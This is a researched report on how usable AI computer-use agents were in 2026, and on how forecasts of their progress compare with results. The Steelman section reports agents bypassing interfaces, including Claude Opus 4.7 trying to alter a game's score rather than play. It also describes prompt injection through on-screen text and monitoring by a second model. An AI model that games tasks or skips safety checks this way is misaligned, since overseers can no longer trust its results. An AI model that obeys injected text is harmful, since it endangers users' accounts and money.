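Other 2026 sources still describe agents as much slower than people. Serafini and colleagues wrote in August that a task a person finishes in two or three minutes can take an agent eight to ten. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of individual interface controls, the fastest configuration took 3.7 times as long as a person, but it ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small, older model. *OSExpert* (March 2026) found that agents took about 5 to 50 times as long as human experts on complex tasks. The September models have probably made the first two comparisons out of date for short tasks. The third comparison is stricter because experts are much faster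 than the students who supplied OSWorld's human baseline.

OpenAI accepts that distinction. a16z interviewed Ari Weinstein and James Sun, two of OpenAI's product leads for computer use, in *OpenAI: When AI Agents Use Computers Faster Than You*. In the Chinese transcript, Z Potentials' *深度｜a16z对谈OpenAI产品负责人* (2026), Weinstein says the product is already faster than an ordinary person and very close to being faster than an expert. The claim about ordinary people fits the independent timings.

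### Cost

Serafini and colleagues estimate that running an agent costs $6–8 an hour, against about $10 for an offshore worker and $30–45 for an American office worker, including overheads. They conclude that agents roughly break even with offshore labour, but they are comparing hourly costs, and by their own account an agent gets much less done in an hour. By their figures, a task that takes a person two and a half minutes and an agent nine would cost about $0.42 offshore, $0.90–1.20 with the agent and $1.25–1.88 in the United States. That makes the agent more than twice as expensive as the offshore worker and only somewhat cheaper than the American, without counting the cost of failures.

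Newer models can now do short tasks for less than a person would cost. Aggarwal and colleagues ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on OSWorld for $0.11 per task, and it scored 91.6%. Astra's best setting got the same score but cost $0.71 per task. The median person takes 112 seconds, which would cost about $0.31 at the offshore rate.

For long tasks, the person checking the work may now cost more than the agent. Astra cost $7.39 per OSWorld 2.0 task in the same tests, while forty minutes of checking by an American office worker would cost $20–30.

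### Range of software

Serafini and colleagues found that agents work best on standardised, repeatable tasks and become brittle when the work departs from written instructions. Su explains that agents find variety hard because some shops ask for an address before payment and others afterwards, and programs use different names for the same thing. Much of what employees know about a company's procedures isn't written down. Sun, who works with OpenAI's business customers, says some companies write their own guidance to teach the model to use their older software.

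Benchmarks provide little evidence about this, because they mostly use common programs or websites that researchers built. Astra's ability clearly isn't confined to OSWorld, though. Aggarwal and colleagues report that it also scored above 90% on MyPCBench, which tests personalised computer use, and CUA-World, which tests long tasks. AI models graded both tests against rubrics and, as with partial scores, an agent can get a high rubric score without finishing the task.

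### Supervision and harm

If someone has to watch the agent throughout, c can't be smaller than the agent's running time. With OpenAI's figure of 40 minutes per task and p = 0.42, watching uses up the entire saving, but at 15 minutes some of it remains. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants working alongside a web agent stepped in for an average of 24 seconds per standard task, while the agent ran for 93 seconds. On average, they were neutral about whether this was faster than working alone.

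Sun points out that a person can watch a slow agent but can't review everything a fast one does. To address this, OpenAI uses a second model to check that each action is safe and matches what the user asked. On the company's own test of tasks chosen to provoke harmful behaviour, this automatic review cut the rate of such behaviour from 22.0% to 4.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 2.4% to 1.8% for Astra. Astra's rate without the review was lower than Sol's with it, so using the better model helped more than adding the review.

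Neither rate measures how often an agent causes harm in ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult tasks. The acceptable error rate also depends on the task. If one task in a thousand went seriously wrong, someone who handed over ten a day would see a serious error about once every hundred working days. Most people could accept that for calendar entries but probably not for bank transfers.

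An agent reads whatever is on the screen, including emails and web pages written by strangers, and it may mistake malicious text there for an instruction from its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A low average failure rate is less reassuring here than it is for ordinary errors, because an attacker can look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. An attack can also do more damage if the agent is logged in to email and a bank than if it can only read public pages. Sun says Astra resists such attacks much better than earlier models, but gives no rate in the interview.

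### Which threshold gives which date

The table gives a looser and a stricter threshold for each condition. The dates show when evidence appeared, so agents may have had the ability somewhat earlier.

| Condition | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability on short tasks | Above OSWorld's 72.4% human baseline: by April 2026 | 95% of tasks finished: not yet shown |
| Reliability on long tasks | A fifth of OSWorld 2.0 tasks finished: June 2026 | Half finished: not yet shown |
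| Speed | Faster than the median person on short tasks: September 2026 | Faster than an expert: not yet, according to OpenAI |
| Cost per short task, before checking | Below a US office worker: August 2026 | Below an offshore worker: September 2026 |
| Range of software | Narrow, repeated workflows: February 2026, according to a founder quoted by Serafini and colleagues | Unfamiliar company software without guidance: little evidence |
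| Supervision | A second model approves most actions: autumn 2026 | Nobody checks the actions or the result: only where errors matter little |
| Harm | Harmful behaviour in under 5% of OpenAI's provocative tasks: September 2026 | Safe with money and private data on the open web: not yet shown |

Someone who uses only the looser column could say agents became broadly usable in autumn 2026. Agents don't yet meet all the conditions in the stricter column, and the last one they meet could easily be harm or range of software.

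### Is computer use solved?

The argument over whether computer use is "solved" is largely about these thresholds. Leon Furze, an education consultant, changed his mind within about a year. In *Initial Impressions of OpenAI's Agents* (2025), he called ChatGPT agent unfinished, unsuccessful and unsafe, and was unimpressed by its attempt at a PowerPoint. In *Computer Using AI is Solved* (2026), he argues that Fable 5.1 and Astra have mostly solved the problem. He regularly uses an agent in his browser to manage parts of his website, update course materials and do business administration. He sells courses about AI but no model of his own, so his change of mind carries some weight. But he is an experienced user working on material he knows well, so he can tell quickly when something is wrong, which keeps c small.

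OpenAI's product leads go further and, in Z Potentials' summary, believe that agents can now do anything a person can do on a computer. The best results on long tasks don't support that, with between 31% and 44% of tasks finished. At Astra's launch, the company claimed that the model could work "often at superhuman speed", and Fortune (2026) described the accompanying video as seamless but staged. In the interview, Weinstein describes Astra more modestly. He says the previous model was already very good, and compares the improvement to the small but important difference between 97% and 99% reliability. Those figures are illustrative, but such an improvement would raise the chance of no failures over ten tasks in a row from 74% to 90%.

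Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), published in July before the September models came out, called agents unreliable, slow and expensive. Steelman is a startup building an alternative. It cited the 20.6% completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 and 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam, and concluded that doing the work yourself was easier. Newer models have made most of this out of date. Completion on OSWorld 2.0 is now at least 1.5 times as high, the top result on Agents' Last Exam is 47.5% (on a newer version), and agents are fast and cheap on short tasks. Steelman also called larger models and more tokens a dead end. That looks doubtful given the progress since July, because the leading agents still rely on large general models.

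Steelman's complaint that agents avoid the interface has held up better. To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's source code, found an internal API and sent the reservation directly. In another task, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to change a game's score instead of playing. Steelman says that agents bypassed the interface in most tasks, but the models differed. GPT-5.5 did work mainly through code, APIs and files, while Opus 4.7 spent about 37% of its effort on those and about 37% on the screen. A customer may not care how the room was booked, but avoiding the interface matters more when the software offers no other route, or when skipping a form also skips a safety check.

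Steelman argues that agents also can't react in time when the screen keeps changing. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) tested this in October, letting the clock run while the model was thinking. Astra had the best score for consistent success across three attempts, at only 36%. The weakness is real, but reacting faster isn't enough to fix it, since a model called Jev-1.13.0 responded in under a second and scored 8%. On the benchmark's web tasks, people did worse than Astra, succeeding 7.3% of the time compared with its 52.2%, apparently because they needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules.

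Su's argument has held up best. In 2025 he wrote that many uses of unsupervised agents need about 95% of tasks to succeed from start to finish, while agents then managed 30–60% on mostly simple benchmarks. The 30–60% figure is out of date, but the 95% requirement still applies, and agents are close to meeting it only on short tasks. Su also said the requirement varies a lot by use, and recommended starting with tedious, low-risk work. On that view, Furze can be right about his own website and an insurer can still be right to wait.

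### Who uses them now

Companies seem to be following Su's advice. Serafini and colleagues describe a consumer-goods data firm that runs 15–20 million automated interactions with web portals a month. Ordinary hand-written programs do the routine work and an agent steps in when a retailer changes its site, so most of these interactions shouldn't count as agent use. The firm halved the engineering team that maintained those programs and moved the staff to other work. A global IT services company uses agents in 27 workflows, which handle about 1,500–2,100 support tickets a day. It hopes to redeploy 20–25% of the staff who work on its low-margin contracts. A recruitment agency uses a cheap model to enter candidates' details after interviews.

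These accounts are anonymous and come from an investor in the field, and they probably overrepresent successes. But they fit the delegation test, because the companies set up a task once, run it many times, and choose work where software can check the result. Some save even more by having the agent do the task once, storing its actions as ordinary code, and calling the model again only when the code breaks. This mostly removes the 318-step problem, because the steps that worked the first time no longer depend on the model getting them right again.

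Almost none of the businesses that a16z spoke to use the consumer products for this. They build on the models' APIs or buy from vendors who do. Published figures on ordinary users are much harder to find, and the signs are mixed. OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser built around its agent, then retired it and moved the features into the ChatGPT desktop app. Microsoft put a similar agent into its Edge browser, but Furze says he hasn't met anyone who knows it exists.

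## How do people forecast when such agents will be broadly usable?

Nobody can measure broad usability directly, so forecasters predict a proxy instead. They extend trends in benchmark scores or time horizons, poll experts, or write scenarios with dates for the next few years. Their forecasts differ by years, partly because they are predicting different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, distinguishes the time until somebody builds a system with a given ability from the time until that system changes anything in the physical world. An agent could pass every benchmark long before most offices trust it with routine work such as expense claims.

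### Extending a benchmark trend

The simplest method extends the trend in past scores. A straight line through percentages eventually passes 100%, so forecasters often convert each score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 99% counts as slightly more progress than one from 50% to 90%. The method assumes that log-odds rise at a steady pace, that the test stays the same, and that a perfect score is possible.

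In December 2024 the best score on the original OSWorld was 24.5%, or −1.13 in log-odds. A year later it was 72.6%, or 0.97, a rise of 2.1. Reaching 90%, or 2.2 in log-odds, required a further rise of 1.22, which would take about seven months at that pace, so the forecast was July 2026.

The forecast came true almost to the week. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official board, lists a score of 90.2% on 25 July 2026 for a full agent system from the company Intelligence Indeed. The best single model, Claude Fable 5, scored 86.0% on 1 August.

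Some of this was luck, because XLANG Lab revised the test in July 2025 and the two starting scores come from different versions. OpenAI's first computer-using model scored 38.1% when OpenAI tested it on the original version, but about 31% on the official leaderboard for the revised one. The difference is roughly 0.3 in log-odds, or two months of progress, though part of it may come from the change of tester. Lowering the 2024 score by that amount moves the forecast date for reaching 90% only about a month earlier.

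The starting scores also mix different kinds of agent. The 72.6% came from Simular's Agent S3, which tried each task ten times and picked the best attempt. Single models give a cleaner comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 22.0% in October 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% on the board a year later, a rise of about 1.75 a year in log-odds. At that rate, the score would be 86.3% on 1 August 2026, almost exactly what Fable 5 scored, and would reach 90% in mid-October.

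The assumption that agents can reach a perfect score matters more when forecasting high scores. If faulty tasks limit agents to 95%, the forecast date for reaching 90% moves from July to mid-September, given the same starting scores. Errors of a few months are probably typical for forecasts made less than a year ahead, with a year of data and scores in the middle of the benchmark's range.

### The same calculation on longer tasks

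OSWorld 2.0 is closer to the work people would like to hand over to agents, but it has only existed since June. The table extrapolates from several pairs of its scores, assuming three months between the June scores and the later ones. The third row uses the lower autumn score but takes its yearly rise from the original OSWorld.

| Scores used | Rise in log-odds per year | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
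|---|---|---|---|
| Binary completion, 20.6% to 31.4% | 2.3 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Binary completion, 20.6% to 44.3% | 4.5 | October 2026 | April 2027 |
| Binary completion, 31.4% at the original OSWorld's pace | 2.1 | January 2027 | February 2028 |
| Partial score, 54.8% to 77.9% | 4.3 | Already passed | December 2026 |

The dates for 90% are more than a year apart, and small changes in the inputs widen the range further. If the 31.4% came two months after the June score instead of three, the date in the top row moves from January 2028 to June 2027, or to July 2028 if it came four months after. Chance adds more uncertainty, because there are only 108 tasks. If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the rise from 20.6% to 31.4% is 0.57 in log-odds, with a margin of error of about 0.6, so those two scores alone are consistent with no improvement.

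They almost certainly improved, since OpenAI's newer model beat its older one on the same tasks. The slower rows are more plausible because their pace matches a full year of progress on the original test, while the jump to 44.3% probably came partly from the August changes to the benchmark. The partial-score row is the least useful for predicting when agents will be broadly usable, because it gives credit for unfinished tasks.

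### Extending time horizons

Benchmark scores stop being informative as they approach 100%, a problem that time horizons avoid. The best-known estimates of time horizons come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time humans take. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

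An agent's chance of success varies between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This pattern helps users, because someone who repeats the same kind of task can learn whether the agent is good at it.

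METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon doubled every 196 days, or about 6.4 months, from 2019 to 2025. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports a faster doubling time since then, about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours on largely software tasks. At that rate, the horizon would reach a full working month, about 167 hours, in September 2027.

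The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR's human times were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, equivalent to about four months of progress.

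METR's time-horizon estimates were even less certain when it had few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a central estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, AI agents would take 13 months to progress from the bottom of that interval to the top. METR has since added longer tasks.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extrapolated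 only from the fast progress on shorter tasks would overestimate later progress.

### Why a software horizon is not a computer-use horizon

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so its figure doesn't show that an agent can do 27 hours of office work half the time. The tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions, and usually have an answer that a program can check. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, but office work often depends on knowing the company. For example, filing an expense claim may involve using a badly designed portal and knowing what a particular manager will accept.

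METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimates time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more for software and reasoning tasks, but 40 to 100 times shorter for OSWorld and the web benchmark WebArena. The horizons were growing at similar rates, with computer use about two years behind. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* notes that the best systems at the time scored only a little over 40% on OSWorld, even though its tasks are short.

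If that gap still held, a 27-hour horizon on software tasks would correspond to a horizon of 16–40 minutes on computer-use tasks. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, agents would become able to finish half of 96-minute tasks between April and August 2027. That is later than the date extrapolated from the benchmark, so the gap may have narrowed.

METR's method offers a rough check. METR had no results for individual OSWorld tasks, so it assumed that the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 1.8 each time task length doubles, as they do on software tasks. The same assumption gives a horizon of about 40–75 minutes for the 31–44% completion on OSWorld 2.0, if every task is treated as the median length. The gap would then be a factor of 20 to 40.

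The assumption fits OSWorld 2.0 badly. Claude Opus 4.7 finished 18.2% of all tasks in June. Given that score, the formula predicts that it would finish at least 30% of tasks shorter than 45 minutes, but it finished no more than 24%. There are few short tasks, but the result fits the earlier finding that length only partly explains what agents find hard. Where length is a poor guide to difficulty, there may be no stable time horizon to extrapolate.

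The recent pace of progress in software may not carry over either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and reinforcement learning therefore works well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Most office work is less demanding than that, but it includes deciding what a vague request means.

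Even for software tasks, horizons measured on benchmarks may not match how AI performs inside software companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam gets the benchmark estimates by converting scores on a general capability index into METR horizons, which adds error. A bigger concern is that some real requests may be impossible. If nobody could complete a fifth of them, even a perfect agent would never succeed more than 80% of the time, however short the tasks were. The gap is probably real, but its size depends heavily on what people ask for.

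### Polling experts and forecasters

People answering a poll can consider factors that no trend line includes, such as regulation, cost and trust. Polling relies on their errors partly cancelling out, which happens less when they all follow the same news. The answers also depend on the exact question, and few large polls ask when an agent will be good enough for ordinary users.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveys more than 300 experts, 60 people with strong forecasting records and 1,400 members of the public. In its first three rounds in 2025, it asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. The share was about 4% in November 2024. The median forecast for 2030 was 18% among experts and 10% among the public. These figures are only loosely related to agents, because an employee who asks a chatbot to reword an email counts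 as assisted.

In the panel's broader question, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one as the best match for the world in December 2030. In the rapid version, AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid version and 28% to choose the slow one. These figures are easy to mistake for the probability of each scenario, but someone who is certain that rapid progress won't happen could still expect 23% of colleagues to say it had. The institute at first reported the figures as probabilities, then corrected the wording in November 2025 after readers objected.

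A well-known question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, is "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" To qualify, a system must, among other things, assemble a model car from instructions. An agent that handled every office program perfectly would not qualify without this ability, so the crowd's forecast could be years later than the date when agents can do office work.

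AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, runs a yearly survey that asks people to forecast more measurable things. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced the latest edition, which closed on 25 January 2026 and covered benchmark scores, company revenues, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion. The previous year's forecasters also gave a median date of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence, defined as "AIs being better than humans at every cognitive task". Agents could be broadly usable well before they met that definition, which covers every other cognitive task as well as all computer use.

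People who put that date in 2030 or earlier did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who put it later, so accuracy over one year is little help in deciding whose long-range date to trust.

Some individual forecasts are more directly relevant. On 14 January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI could probably organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including finding a date, tracking replies and ordering the food and cake. She was about 80% confident in predictions of this kind. She expected that a wedding for 100 guests, with a venue, caterers and a seating plan, would probably still be too hard. Both tasks make good forecasting questions about computer-using agents because they involve websites, messages and changes of plan, and an ordinary person could judge the result.

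Polls have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over 18 months skilled forecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

### Writing a dated scenario

A scenario describes what happens month by month. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Writing a scenario forces forecasters to make their assumptions fit together, and gives readers specific claims to check. But a scenario assumes a long chain of events, and a vivid one can easily seem more likely than it is. If it needs five developments and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole scenario has only a 33% chance.

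When a scenario turns out wrong, forecasters can still use it by comparing actual progress with the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they revised this to about 75%. Something the scenario placed two years ahead would take two years and eight months at 75% of the pace, or just over three years at 65%. These adjusted timelines assume that the pace stays constant, which is doubtful in a scenario whose main claim is that AI will speed up AI research.

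### The case for a fast arrival

That claim is also the main argument for short timelines. If AI systems take over much of the work of improving AI, computer use should improve along with everything else, and faster than past trends suggest. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Such AI would be able to do nearly everything people hope for from computer-using agents.

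The biggest reason the forecasters changed their forecast was a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. The forecasters took this to mean that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times normal. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November at less than 4%.

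They then tried several simple extrapolations, most of which gave a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028 for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods depend on the same recent acceleration and the public version of METR's study is heavily redacted. Mowshowitz thinks it is right to shorten timelines, but he puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

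In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, after switching to METR's newer data and shortening their estimates of the doubling time. A median that moves by more than a year in one quarter should have an error margin of at least that size, even when new evidence justifies the change.

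In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also acknowledge that their group's older method is limited because nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to replace programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Anyone predicting the end of routine office work from a time horizon has the same problem.

### The case for a slow arrival

Ege Erdil is a useful sceptic because he co-founded a startup that aims to automate all work, so he has no commercial reason to play AI down. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put his median for full automation of remote work at around 2045. He argued that economic and computing trends didn't support a much earlier date, and that software improvements alone were unlikely to set off runaway progress. The Dwarkesh Podcast also gave 2045 or later as the forecast he shared with his co-founder,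 Tamay Besiroglu.

Erdil has since moved his forecast earlier. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that on 27 November Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an acceleration in AI research would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put that chance above 50%. They agreed that either figure was high enough to require serious planning.

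Erdil's estimate that full automation is 14 years away is a poor guide to when agents will be useful, because it depends on the last few tasks to be automated. He still expects rapid progress in computer use, and forecasts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store. That would take good control of a fast-moving screen, a skill on which GPT-6 Astra achieved only 36% consistent success in October.

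Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher and a co-author of the 2017 World of Bits paper, said in October 2025 that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. He thought agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use computers well and couldn't keep learning from experience, and that fixing all this would take about ten years.

The complaint about computer use quickly became outdated. The best single model's score on the OSWorld leaderboard rose from 62.9% that month to 86.0% ten months later. In February 2026, Karpathy said that coding agents had basically started to work in December. He had changed his mind about programming but did not withdraw the ten-year estimate. His point about learning still matters for office work. A new employee who learns that one supplier always sends invoices twice will remember it next month, while an agent will need someone to write it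 down or a harness that stores it.

The remaining argument is that organisations change slowly even when the technology works. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He takes seriously the possibility that AI will begin to improve itself, but doesn't think it changes this conclusion. He accepts, however, that such a break with past trends could overturn his broader view that AI's effects are best understood as those of a normal technology.

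Slow adoption is good evidence against a sudden change across the economy, but weaker evidence against an early date for broad usability. A firm may take two years to approve an agent that would save its staff time today, because it has to settle who is liable for mistakes and which accounts the agent may open. Such delays affect when most offices use agents, but have less bearing on when a freelancer could benefit from handing her expenses to one. Some obstacles delay both adoption and usability. For example, if a company has never written down how it handles unusual claims, an agent may lack the guidance it needs to process them even after the company approves it.

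## How accurate have the forecasts been?

Forecasts of computer-use scores a year or less ahead have been fairly accurate, though most predicted slower progress than occurred. Forecasts of how much people would use agents, or pay for AI in general, have been less accurate.

### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest's survey about 2025 was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). In one question, respondents forecast the best score any AI system would reach on OSWorld by the end of 2025. Their median forecast was 60%, and the actual best score was 72.6%.

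The respondents weren't typical of the public or of AI researchers. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its own newsletter, according to Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Three-quarters of respondents saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. People with these views tend to expect fast progress, yet their median forecast for OSWorld was too low.

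| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Short computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real Python projects | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (1 = an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

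Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the recorded result was 66.3%. That result was later corrected to 72.6%, which doubled the error to 12.6 points, the second-largest among the four benchmarks scored in percentages. Measured in log-odds, agents improved 1.4 times as much on OSWorld as the median forecaster expected. They improved 1.9 times as much as expected on Cybench and 0.7 times as much on SWE-bench Verified, the only one of the five benchmarks where forecasters expected too much improvement. Part of the Cybench error came from the survey, which gave the best score as 35% when a US government institute had already measured 45%.

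The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect because the errors of two groups happened to offset each other. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards.

Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. For OSWorld, 85.8% of the 127 usable ranges contained it, so these forecasters had a reasonable idea of how uncertain they were. Epoch AI may have calculated this figure before the correction, in which case the true share is probably a bit lower.

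The respondents who explained their OSWorld forecasts disagreed about what made the tasks hard. Some saw them as engineering problems that would be solved with enough time and effort, and forecast high scores. Others thought the tasks needed visual skills that language models lacked. Epoch AI thinks this worry was overstated, because agents can do much of OSWorld without the graphical interface.

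### Manifold and Metaculus

Two forecasting sites hosted the same question. In Manifold's version, *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, traders bet play money on ranges of scores, and the prices serve as probabilities. The final price implied an 83% probability for the correct range, a score of 70–80%. This is weak evidence of foresight, because the leading scores were public by then.

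A sister market on Manifold that closed in February 2025 is a better test. Traders gave a 24% chance to a score of 80–90%, 21% to 70–80% and 18% to 60–70%, with the rest spread over other ranges. The median forecast was about 73%, almost exactly the eventual result, but the market was tiny.

Traders on the larger market argued about which results should count. The rules excluded any system that uses the answer checker to pick the best of several attempts, because the students who set the human baseline had only one try. One trader argued that Agent S3, which scored the 72.6%, qualified because it chose among its ten attempts without access to the checker. The rules also excluded systems that cost more than a person's wages for the same task. At the American rates above, the limit is about $1.00–1.50 for two minutes' work, but none of the traders said what Agent S3's ten attempts cost.

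These details affect how accurate the survey's forecast looks. The forecast of 60% was close if it referred to single models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62.9% in October. If systems like Agent S3 count, the forecast was several months too slow. Manifold traders noted that a research system called CoAct-1 had already claimed 60.76% in August.

The last Metaculus estimate for OSWorld was 71.9%, less than a point from the result, but only 12 people had contributed to it. The estimate was already 70.8% in February 2025, from ten people, and 72.3% in June, from 11, so the forecasters weren't simply copying the leaderboard at the last minute. The middle half of the June forecast ran from 62.9% to 82.3%. The forecasters did less well on related questions. In February they expected 89.3% on SWE-bench Verified, eight points too high, and 70.3% on Cybench, about 12 points too low. With so few forecasters,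 the accuracy on OSWorld could easily have been luck.

### What AI 2027 predicted

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) opened its scenario with a chapter on mid-2025 called "Stumbling Agents". It predicted that companies would advertise computer-using agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but that the agents would struggle to become widely used. A footnote predicted that they would score 65% on OSWorld, up from Operator's 38%. In the scenario, the leading company's agent would reach 80% in private around December 2025, and the public would get agents that good in about April 2026.

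Early checks of the 65% prediction reached very different conclusions. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), posted in mid-July, put the best score at 45.2%, a gain of seven points instead of the 27 the scenario required. It suggested that the early milestones might take twice as long as predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had meant "mid-2025" to be the end of August, and admitted that they had never made this clear.

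Less than three months later, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged the predictions accurate, though the scores had arrived a few weeks late. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored about 62% on 29 September, and Agent S3 reached 70% on 3 October. If scores had risen steadily in log-odds from 38% in early April to 65% at the end of August, and continued at that rate, they would also have reached about 70% by 3 October. The scenario therefore had the pace about right, although it had looked badly wrong in July. Scores jump when a strong system comes out, so a check made just before a release can be very misleading.

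A reader, Aaron Staley, objected that the comparison mixed two tests. AI 2027 referred to the original OSWorld, while the autumn scores came from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 28% on the original and 35.8% on the corrected version, and Staley estimated that the best score on the original was only about 55.6%. The post's author replied that Operator had scored lower on the corrected version. Staley then withdrew the claim that progress was obviously slower than predicted, though he still preferred to judge the scenario on SWE-bench Verified. The two models' scores moved in opposite directions by similar amounts in log-odds, each equivalent to about two months of progress. The change of test therefore leaves the date uncertain by about two months in either direction, which is more than the delay in dispute.

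The 80% prediction is harder to grade because companies rarely publish scores for unreleased models, so outsiders can't tell what the best private agent scored in December 2025. The best accepted public score that month was 72.6%. A startup called AGI, Inc. had claimed 76.3% in October, but its entry soon disappeared from the official board. Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% by June 2026, so the public part of the prediction came true no more than about two months late.

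Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was 65% as fast as they had predicted in the scenario. They based this on several averages, which ranged from 58% to 66%. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues revised the estimate to 70–90%. In November Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario, but that estimate isn't about computer use.

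Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded the prediction about consumer agents as correct. They cite a launch animation of ChatGPT agent booking a trip as an example of the advertising, and say that such agents did struggle to get widespread usage. They are probably right, but they were grading themselves, they give no usage figures, and the scenario never defined how much use would count as widespread. The July post similarly criticised an online tracker that had credited the scenario with 100% accuracy, because many of the predictions it counted were obvious, very general or already true when the scenario came out.

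Larsen and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, ranked 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey, according to AI Futures Project. Their co-authors Dean and Lifland had helped to create the survey. AI Futures Project lists only staff who agreed to have their names published, so the group as a whole may have done worse.

### A birthday party and a wedding

Cotra's January forecasts include tasks closer to what an ordinary user would ask of an agent. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing a child's birthday party by the end of 2026, but only 20% for a wedding.

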